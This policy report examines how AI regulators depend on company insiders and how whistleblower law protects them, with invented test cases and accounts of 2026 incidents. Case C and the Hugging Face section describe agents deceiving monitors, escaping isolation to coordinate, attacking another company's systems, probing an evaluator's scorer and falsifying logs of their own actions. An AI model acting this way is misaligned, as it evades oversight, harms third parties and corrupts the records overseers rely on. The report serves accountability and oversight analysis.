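# How AI Regulators Depend on Company Insiders, and How the Law Protects Those Who Disclose

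## Insiders, regulators and protected disclosure: the basic ideas

Whistleblower protection law stops employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing or danger at work. It is particularly useful in the AI industry, where a handful of companies build the most capable systems and their staff are the first, and sometimes the only, people to learn what those systems can do. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or whether a company ran the tests it promised, may not find out until someone inside the company speaks up. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), therefore treats such laws as "essentially an information-gathering authority", a low-cost way to change the incentives of people who hold information the public needs.

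An insider is a current or former employee, contractor, adviser or board member with non-public knowledge of an AI company's work. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the whistleblower. Retaliation is punishment for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit, or the loss of pay or shares.

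### The companies, their overseers and their insiders

Legislators have decided which companies count as building "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones, mainly by how much computation the companies use to train them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The European Union's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations for a model on the EU market unless the European AI Office grants a waiver, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026),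 a guide for laboratory staff from the testing organisation METR.

Few companies cross either threshold, and outsiders cannot always tell which ones do. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers under the Californian definition in January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. In the same week, Kodama and Chen named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies that Californian and European rules govern. The lists differ partly because LawAI counted only companies publicly known to have passed the threshold, and developers often do not publish their training figures. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared the Californian law with the main federal proposal, expected more companies to qualify soon, so the January count is probably too low by now. The California Legislature anticipated the problem of verification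 and required the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to these definitions each year, to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a company falls under them.

American states have so far gone further than Congress in regulating frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks (a developer's published rules for testing its models and limiting severe risks), according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Connecticut took a narrower approach, focusing on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*. In *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, the Reuters reporters Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no federal law aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI, and no broad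 duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A federal bill to protect insiders, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Two California offices handle most of the work under SB 53. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their conclusions about catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state attorney general receives reports from employees, and only the attorney general can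 sue for the law's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation.

In Europe the corresponding body is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It receives serious-incident reports from companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and it runs an online tool for whistleblowers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom are government institutes that test models. They work largely with the developers' agreement and cannot license or fine a company. Some older regulators also have some authority over AI companies. Merken and Scarcella point to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules give listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material to investors. They also point to the Federal Trade Commission, which could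 pursue a company that misrepresented the safety of its systems.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the division of labour on which SB 53 depends. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. Verification requires people who know what to look for, and there are few of them. One contributor to the study has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and another OpenAI.

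Different people inside an AI company know different things about its risks. A safety researcher sees test results, an engineer may notice that a model has got around one of its controls, and a board member hears what the executives tell the board. Contractors are also important sources because, as LawAI notes, frontier companies often hire them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. Gantt writes that employees have "unique visibility" into the risks. How far a regulator depends on these insiders is determined by how much it could learn in other ways.

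### Whistleblowing, leaking and expert advice

Public argument tends not to distinguish these activities, though the law treats them very differently. In LawAI's guide, the central example of whistleblowing is an employee who reports the employer's lawbreaking to the authorities. If the employer could fire that person, others would keep quiet, so the public interest in enforcing the law justifies limiting the employer's freedom. Most of the disputes over AI concern cases that differ from this one because the person is a contractor, the conduct is dangerous but lawful, or the report goes to a newspaper.

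Leaking means passing confidential information to someone whom the owner has not authorised to have it, most often a journalist. The information may concern a crime, a product launch, a lobbying plan or anything else. In December 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticised Anthropic over the leaked text of a draft federal AI bill which, he said, the company had been quietly circulating. Lobbying for a bill is lawful, so a statute that protects only reports of lawbreaking would not protect an employee who passed on such a document, however much the public gained from reading it. A leaker can also be a whistleblower. Daniel Ellsberg, still one of the best-known whistleblowers, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, to the press.

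Experts who give advice or testimony share knowledge, usually by invitation, and need not accuse anyone or reveal a secret. An engineer might explain to legislators how laboratories measure a model's ability to write malicious software, using only published work. Testimony becomes whistleblowing when the witness discloses non-public facts about wrongdoing, and some laws cover this. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who testify at an official hearing or inquiry, as long as they have reasonable grounds for thinking that their evidence reveals lawbreaking. Ordinary policy advice has no such protection. It may still carry a risk, because a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticising the company, can cover statements based entirely on public facts.

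### Five questions for any protection

LawAI sorts whistleblower law by whom it covers, what they may report, what remedies they have and which channels they may use. It also examines what the authorities can do with a report. These five questions apply to any statute, bill or company policy.

*Whom does it protect?* Employment law usually covers employees, which can leave out contractors, advisers and outside testers. Some laws cover more people, and some give certain employees more protection than others. SB 53 gives its special protection for reports of catastrophic risk only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The federal bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500.

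The reporting threshold sets how unlawful or how serious a matter must be before the law protects a report of it. It also sets how sure the person reporting must be. A test of "good faith" requires only an honest belief, while "reasonable cause to believe" requires grounds that would persuade a sensible person in the same position. Neither test requires the whistleblower to turn out to be right.

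The most common threshold for protection is a breach of law, largely for historical reasons. Townhall's *Let Whistleblowers Whistle* (2026), an opinion column, counts more than 60 federal statutes with some protection for private-sector whistleblowers, many of which Congress passed only after major scandals. In finance, dangerous conduct is usually illegal, since hiding losses from investors is already fraud, so a law that protects reports of lawbreaking covers most of what matters. But an AI company may be able to release a dangerous model without breaking any law, and in that case the same law would not protect staff who reported the danger.

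In an example from LawAI, internal tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking (tricking it past its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. Under California's general statute, she has no protection unless the release broke some law or regulation. This problem had already come up in practice. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. An Illinois statute that predates the frontier laws is broader. It protects employees in any industry who report,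 in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Whether a disclosure is protected can depend on the channel, meaning who receives it. This may be a manager, a company hotline, a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator or the press, and a report that is protected through one channel could get the same person fired through another. The law does not always make clear which channels are protected. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds it uncertain whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53. There are serious reasons to limit the protected channels. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, LawAI warns, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one employee with access to them, and publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help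 others reproduce it. These are strong reasons not to protect disclosures on the open internet, but much weaker reasons to exclude reports to a government office that can keep them secret.

A worker punished for a disclosure can usually sue or complain to an agency, and seek money or the old job back. Much depends on who has to prove why the worker was dismissed, and on whether a court can step in before the case ends, since the worker may be without pay in the meantime.

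A ban on retaliation protects the person who reports a problem but does not require anyone to investigate it. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. In LawAI's reading, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law.

A disclosure is protected only if the person, the subject and the channel all qualify under the law. An employee can lose all protection by reporting a grave danger to the wrong recipient or a trivial matter to the right one. A law can therefore look generous on one condition and still protect very few disclosures.

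### Four test cases

The four cases below are invented so that the laws can be compared on the same facts. In each, the company is a large frontier developer based in California, and the insider has signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement. To apply the law of another place, we change only where the insider works.

Case A concerns the size of the danger. A safety employee, whose job is to assess severe risks, concludes from internal tests that a model due for release could give expert-level help to someone making a chemical weapon. She estimates that a single attack would kill about 40 people, seriously injure few others and cause far less than $1 billion in property damage. Her managers have seen the results and intend to go ahead. She knows of no law the release would break, and the company has published nothing false about it. She tells the state attorney general. Her estimate falls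 below the California Legislature's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

In case B, the doubt is whether the law protects the person, a tester who works for the company under contract and is not its employee. The company published a safety report stating that its model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons in testing. The tester had run some of those tests and, before publication, had given the company his results, which showed the opposite. He tells the authorities that the statement is false. Under SB 53, a frontier developer breaks the law if it gives a materially false or misleading account of the catastrophic risks its models pose, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith, so he may well be reporting a breach.

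In Case C, an engineer maintains the company's computing systems and has no part in assessing risk. He learns that a model in ordinary use inside the company deceived the software that monitors it and escaped some of its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Under SB 53 that is a critical safety incident even though nobody was hurt. The company discovered it more than 15 days ago and, as far as he can find out, has not told the Office of Emergency Services. He cannot check, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law. He reports the incident to the state based only on what his colleagues have told him.

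In case D, legal protection depends on who receives the disclosure. Like the employee in case A, a safety researcher assesses severe risks as her job, and she knows that her company has withheld test results from the public and the government that show a serious danger. The danger is grave enough, and her evidence good enough, that the law would protect her if she took the results to the attorney general. Instead, in one version, she gives them to an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests AI models and has the expertise to judge the results. In the other, she gives them to a journalist, who can publish them.

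## Working out what a regulator cannot see from outside an AI company

Without help from a company's staff, a regulator can learn about a frontier model in four main ways. It can read what the company publishes, collect legally required incident reports, test the model before release if the company agrees, and study the work of outside evaluators. All four give officials incomplete information. The visibility gap is the difference between what a developer knows about its models and what officials can learn in these ways.

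Officials have to make policy despite this gap in their knowledge. In the Carnegie study, Ziosi and co-authors call this an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 partly addresses the dilemma, because legislators can later use the evidence that companies disclose under it. This "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its weakness is that the companies under scrutiny produce most of the evidence. If a company omits something, either by choice or because nobody there noticed it, officials may not know that anything is missing.

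### What companies publish and report

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Kodama and Chen note that the commitments in the framework bind the company. An official can learn from the framework which dangers the company claims to test for and what it has promised to do about them, but not whether it has kept those promises. *California AI policy report outlines proposed comprehensive regulatory framework*, Mondaq's commentary on the 2025 California report, describes much of the industry's transparency as performative and quotes the report on "systemic opacity in key areas".

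Even a detailed risk report can rest on evidence that its readers never see. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how its staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out. An official with only the published report would have had to trust Anthropic's account of this evidence.

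Mandatory incident reports go further, because a company must send them even when the news is bad. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories must also send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will require a report within 72 hours.

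Under these duties, a company that fails to notice an incident has nothing to report, and the definitions of an incident are narrow. Besides the kind of deception in case C, California's list covers deaths or injuries from loss of control over a model, a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. It does not cover deceptive behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, August 2026) identifies the resulting problem for American lawmakers of how to deal with serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

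### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

A government laboratory that tests a model itself does not have to rely on the company's description of it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting on 4 August intended to end confusion over the rules. The administration had finalised its testing framework by then but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even disclose whether a company took part. OpenAI's submission of its GPT-6 Astra model for review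 became public only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it.

Federal testers may therefore know a good deal that nobody else does. A state attorney general or an employee deciding whether to report a danger cannot find out what the testers know. Because the standards are secret, the employee also cannot tell whether her company has met them. Testing is tied to a planned release, so the testers may never see a model that the company keeps for its own use.

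On 29 September 2026 the administration added a second voluntary scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies made four commitments, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- to run internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
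- to give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
- to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- to appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The teams and the auditor, which the company chooses, report to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to tell a government body what they found. For now, a regulator gains information from the accord only if a company or its auditor decides to publish it. The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing, and it offers no protection to employees who think the controls are failing. The signatories did agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord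 Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

### Outside evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators worked with the companies informally. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had piloted some evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal arrangements that guaranteed access. Its list of publications now includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and summaries of pre-release evaluations of an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, all published between October 2025 and early November 2026. Its staff also spent three weeks at each company trying to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents internally. At OpenAI, they worked with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which shows that outsiders can find things a company's own staff have missed.

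Anthropic has since promised to place evaluators inside the company, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September essay, and OpenAI has promised something similar. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers access comparable to an employee's, with company laptops, office space and the internal tools that its own risk teams use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified.

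Press accounts differ on what happens to information in those categories, which cover customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae reports that employees may not share such information with METR at all. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, describes the categories only as grounds for redaction. If Infobae is right, METR could not tell whether Anthropic had withheld something important on some subjects.

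METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic also has a middle tier, whose members receive less information but can publish without permission, and a lower tier for narrow reviews, where organisations such as the biosecurity group SecureBio need Anthropic's approval to publish. When an evaluator has found nothing alarming, a regulator needs to know which tier that evaluator was in.

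### What only staff can supply

The four sources provide the least information about unreleased models. Staff know which models are running inside the company, what those models can reach and which safeguards are switched off. The summaries of internal use that large developers send to California can cover only what the company chose to assess. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model mainly responsible for the July incident as a "highly capable, internal-only research model". It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose pre-release evaluation METR had summarised on 26 June. An official who had read that summary would have known about the model OpenAI was releasing but not about the internal one.

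Published reports also contain little about tests that the company dropped or rushed. Readers see only the results that the company chose to describe, so they can't tell whether it abandoned a test or ran one on an earlier version of the model. The EU Code recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release. The people who worked to the company's schedule know whether evaluators got 20 days or five, but readers may not.

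Internal dissent is also hard to see. SB 53 requires large developers to let risk staff report concerns anonymously and to send them monthly updates on the company's response. The staff's reports go to the company's leaders, not the state, so a regulator may know that a company released a model but not that its safety team had advised against it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies publicly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to CBS News. Officials could see from this how many insiders were worried, but not which models or decisions had caused the worry.

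The last kind of information is how a company's actual practice differs from its stated practice. A company may describe its safeguards accurately for one setting while staff work without them in another. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses in its products would have identified the agents' conduct as unsafe, but the models were running in an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards. The engineers who set up that evaluation could have corrected anyone who assumed that OpenAI's research had the same protections as its products.

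### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident, and when

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into some of Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The order in which people learned of the break-in is a good test of the official sources.

OpenAI began the evaluation on 7 or 8 July. By the evening of 8 July, some agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and on 11 July they attacked Hugging Face. The activity died down over the next two days. The public knew nothing about it, and OpenAI may not have known either. The *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) from the advocacy group Public Citizen cites a Reuters report of 24 July, whose sources said that OpenAI did not notice for a week.

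Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company announced that earlier that week it had detected an intrusion driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company did not know which model was behind the agents, or whether the attackers had used a commercial service or a freely downloadable model. A regulator who read the announcement that day would have known that something serious had happened but would have had no reason to call OpenAI.

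OpenAI came forward on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described a separate incident the day before, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in the investigation. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) added that it was working with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) contrasted that seven-point update with the 23-page report that Hugging Face published alongside it, to which OpenAI had contributed.

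The outside assessment, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August together with OpenAI's own account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood based it on six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers. Some had also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and the researchers found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The company records a regulator relies on may therefore be wrong even if nobody at the company has altered them.

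OpenAI set the terms of the assessment. It chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information. METR stated that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, except where its text noted otherwise. The researchers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They returned twice after the first visit, the second time because OpenAI offered them fuller data after they pointed out that theirs were incomplete. They described OpenAI as very forthcoming. Even so, the work fell well short of the full investigation METR proposed, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

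METR's assessment did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for preventing a repeat, or earlier incidents in training. It therefore added a great deal about what the agents did but very little about what people at OpenAI knew. In September it was still unclear whether staff had seen warning signs in June, whether they had raised them, and who had decided when to go public. That month Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Unless OpenAI answers in full, officials will probably have to ask the employees.

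*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, correctly points out that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. All three writers help AI whistleblowers and are arguing for stronger protection. But if Reuters' sources were right, OpenAI was not concealing the incident for much of that time, because it had not noticed it. Whistleblower protection would not have helped during those days, but it might have helped earlier. The article also says that OpenAI had already caught agents breaking out of their confinement to work together, and had still failed to monitor the reasoning of the group that attacked Hugging Face. Staff who knew about the earlier behaviour could have warned an authority before July.

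### The Australian Medicare site and other late disclosures

More incidents came to light in September. Koch and his co-authors mention incidents involving a German-language wiki, a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and US government agency websites. They write that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it, and refused to tell members of Congress about others. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

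The Medicare case is the most important of these for a regulator because it involved a government's own service. To judge how well disclosure worked, a regulator would need to know when the agents reached the site, when OpenAI discovered this, and when it told the Australian government. Koch and his co-authors give none of these dates and cite only New York Times coverage from 23 September. If OpenAI took a long time to discover the access, that would point to poor monitoring, which better technical controls might fix. If it knew about the access long before it told the government, a protected channel for employees could have made a difference. Without the dates, the case shows that an AI company can hold information a government needs about the government's own systems, but it does not show that OpenAI deliberately delayed reporting the access.

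### How far the fraud figures apply

Advocates often cite a fraud-detection statistic to support the case for relying on insiders. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting such laws, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that whistleblower protections in other industries uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal on private accountability in AI, which is not a study of fraud. The numbers probably originated with the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which surveys its members about frauds they have investigated, including how each was first detected.

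If so, the figures cover only detected fraud, and Ganz and Koch's wording is too strong. Nobody knows how much fraud goes undetected. Suppose companies suffer 1,000 frauds and discover 100 of them, 40 through tips. Tips would have exposed 4% of all fraud, but the survey would show 40%. The survey also doesn't measure the effect of whistleblower laws, because some tips come from customers and suppliers, and some employees would have spoken up without legal protection. The cases that fraud examiners investigate are also not a random sample of all frauds.

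The comparison with AI has further problems. Fraud is a crime with a victim and missing money, so an employee who sees it usually recognizes it. A dangerous capability may not have harmed anyone yet, and competent researchers can disagree about whether it is dangerous. That would make tips less reliable in AI than in accounting. But customers and suppliers cannot see an unreleased model, so a larger share of useful tips would have to come from staff. Internal audit is also a poor stand-in for an embedded evaluator, since internal auditors work for the company. There are also too few frontier developers for anyone to produce a comparable figure for AI yet.

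Even in a field where auditing is well established, people who happened to notice something uncovered more of the known cases than internal auditors did. Auditing of AI companies is much newer, so it probably doesn't yet catch enough to make tips unnecessary.

### Could evaluators replace insiders?

The argument that embedded evaluators could replace whistleblowers is stronger than it was a year ago. An embedded evaluator can ask for documents, run its own tests and talk to staff without anyone risking a career. It can compare what several teams know, while a single employee may have seen only part of the problem. It may also be better at judging the evidence. If METR can publish without a veto, a regulator might get a steady supply of careful assessments instead of an occasional alarming leak.

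The first objection is that the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. Others in the article welcomed the arrangement. More staff would resolve much of Krell's objection.

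Even with more staff, outside investigators would still work on terms set by the company. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's conditions for the July investigation extremely restrictive. The reader wanted the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, and suggested that legislation should force companies to submit to investigation when an incident is severe enough. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It said this had influenced its judgement in drafting and redacting the report, though it stood by its conclusions.

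Financial ties can make this worse. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR is in a stronger position because it declined payment from OpenAI.

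Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the most important feature of bank supervision, which is that the examiners work for the regulator and report what they learn to it. METR works for neither the state nor the company, and it has promised the companies confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, which they discuss by codename. An embedded evaluator may therefore learn what is hidden from outsiders without telling the regulator anything beyond what it is free to publish.

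Evaluators also depend on insiders. METR's proposals for investigating incidents include interviews with employees, and Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on AI risk. How much the team learns will depend on whether staff believe it is safe to talk. Two days after the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of them a former contact for the outside evaluators of the Hugging Face incident, on grounds that the three dispute. Employees at any laboratory who read about the dismissals may decide to answer evaluators' questions but volunteer nothing else.

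## Weighing what current and former employees say

An official who hears from an insider has to decide how much of the account to believe, often without seeing the test results or messages behind it. Insiders have informed AI policy through testimony, public resignations, joint letters, advisory work and government jobs. Their claims range from specific security flaws that someone could check to personal estimates of the odds of human extinction, and officials need to treat the two very differently.

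### Testimony in Washington and New York

In September 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned under oath four people who had worked at Google, Meta or OpenAI, or had sat on OpenAI's board. Senator Josh Hawley said that, unlike the executives who had testified earlier, they "don't have quite the vested interest in painting that rosy picture" (Hendrix, 2024).

The most specific disclosure came from William Saunders, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told senators that for long periods, flaws in the company's access controls would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. It is hard to see how else a regulator could have learned this, because a weakness that no one has exploited yet produces no incident to report, and OpenAI was publicly claiming to take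 security seriously. Saunders also described the end of the Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling systems able to deceive their supervisors. He said its leaders resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the senators about a gap between what people in AI companies believed and what policymakers thought they believed (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). She wrote that talk of human-level AI sounded like science fiction or marketing in Washington, while many of the scientists building it considered it a serious goal and some expected to reach it in as little as one to three years. She also wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line", but she gave no example that the senators could follow up.

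*‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the New York City Council heard three former researchers on 5 October 2026 while considering ten bills on AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, came voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Anthropic had already disclosed in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It is much harder for outsiders to learn how carefully staff check the code.

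Turner's account is easier to verify. He said he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. If so, Google has the 25 pages and knows the date it signed. Turner had already told the story in an essay in July, so the hearing mainly put it on an official record.

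The companies' witnesses also testified under oath. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own*, 2026). Menin asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she did not know and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was acceptable (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). Asked about the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed days earlier, Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). The former researchers could describe the work but no longer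 had access to it, while OpenAI, which still had all the relevant records, sent a policy official who could not answer the question.

Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law.

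### Coxon's resignation

By the time Coxon spoke in New York, news of his resignation had reached far more people than any hearing. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the industry's staff sincerely think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express the same fear in private.

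The new information for officials was what insiders believe, and Coxon had unusually good support on this point. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, replied publicly that Coxon was right about those beliefs. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also wrote that current models do not pose that threat, and Coxon agreed.

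Coxon could say much less about the companies' conduct. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but was concerned about what the company might do as the pressure to win increased. A legislator could fairly conclude from the episode that senior staff at a leading company are frightened, but a second colleague sharing that fear does not establish whether it is justified.

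### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Joint letters show how widely insiders share a view. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatories that day. They included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list on GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A day later the total had passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (text reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

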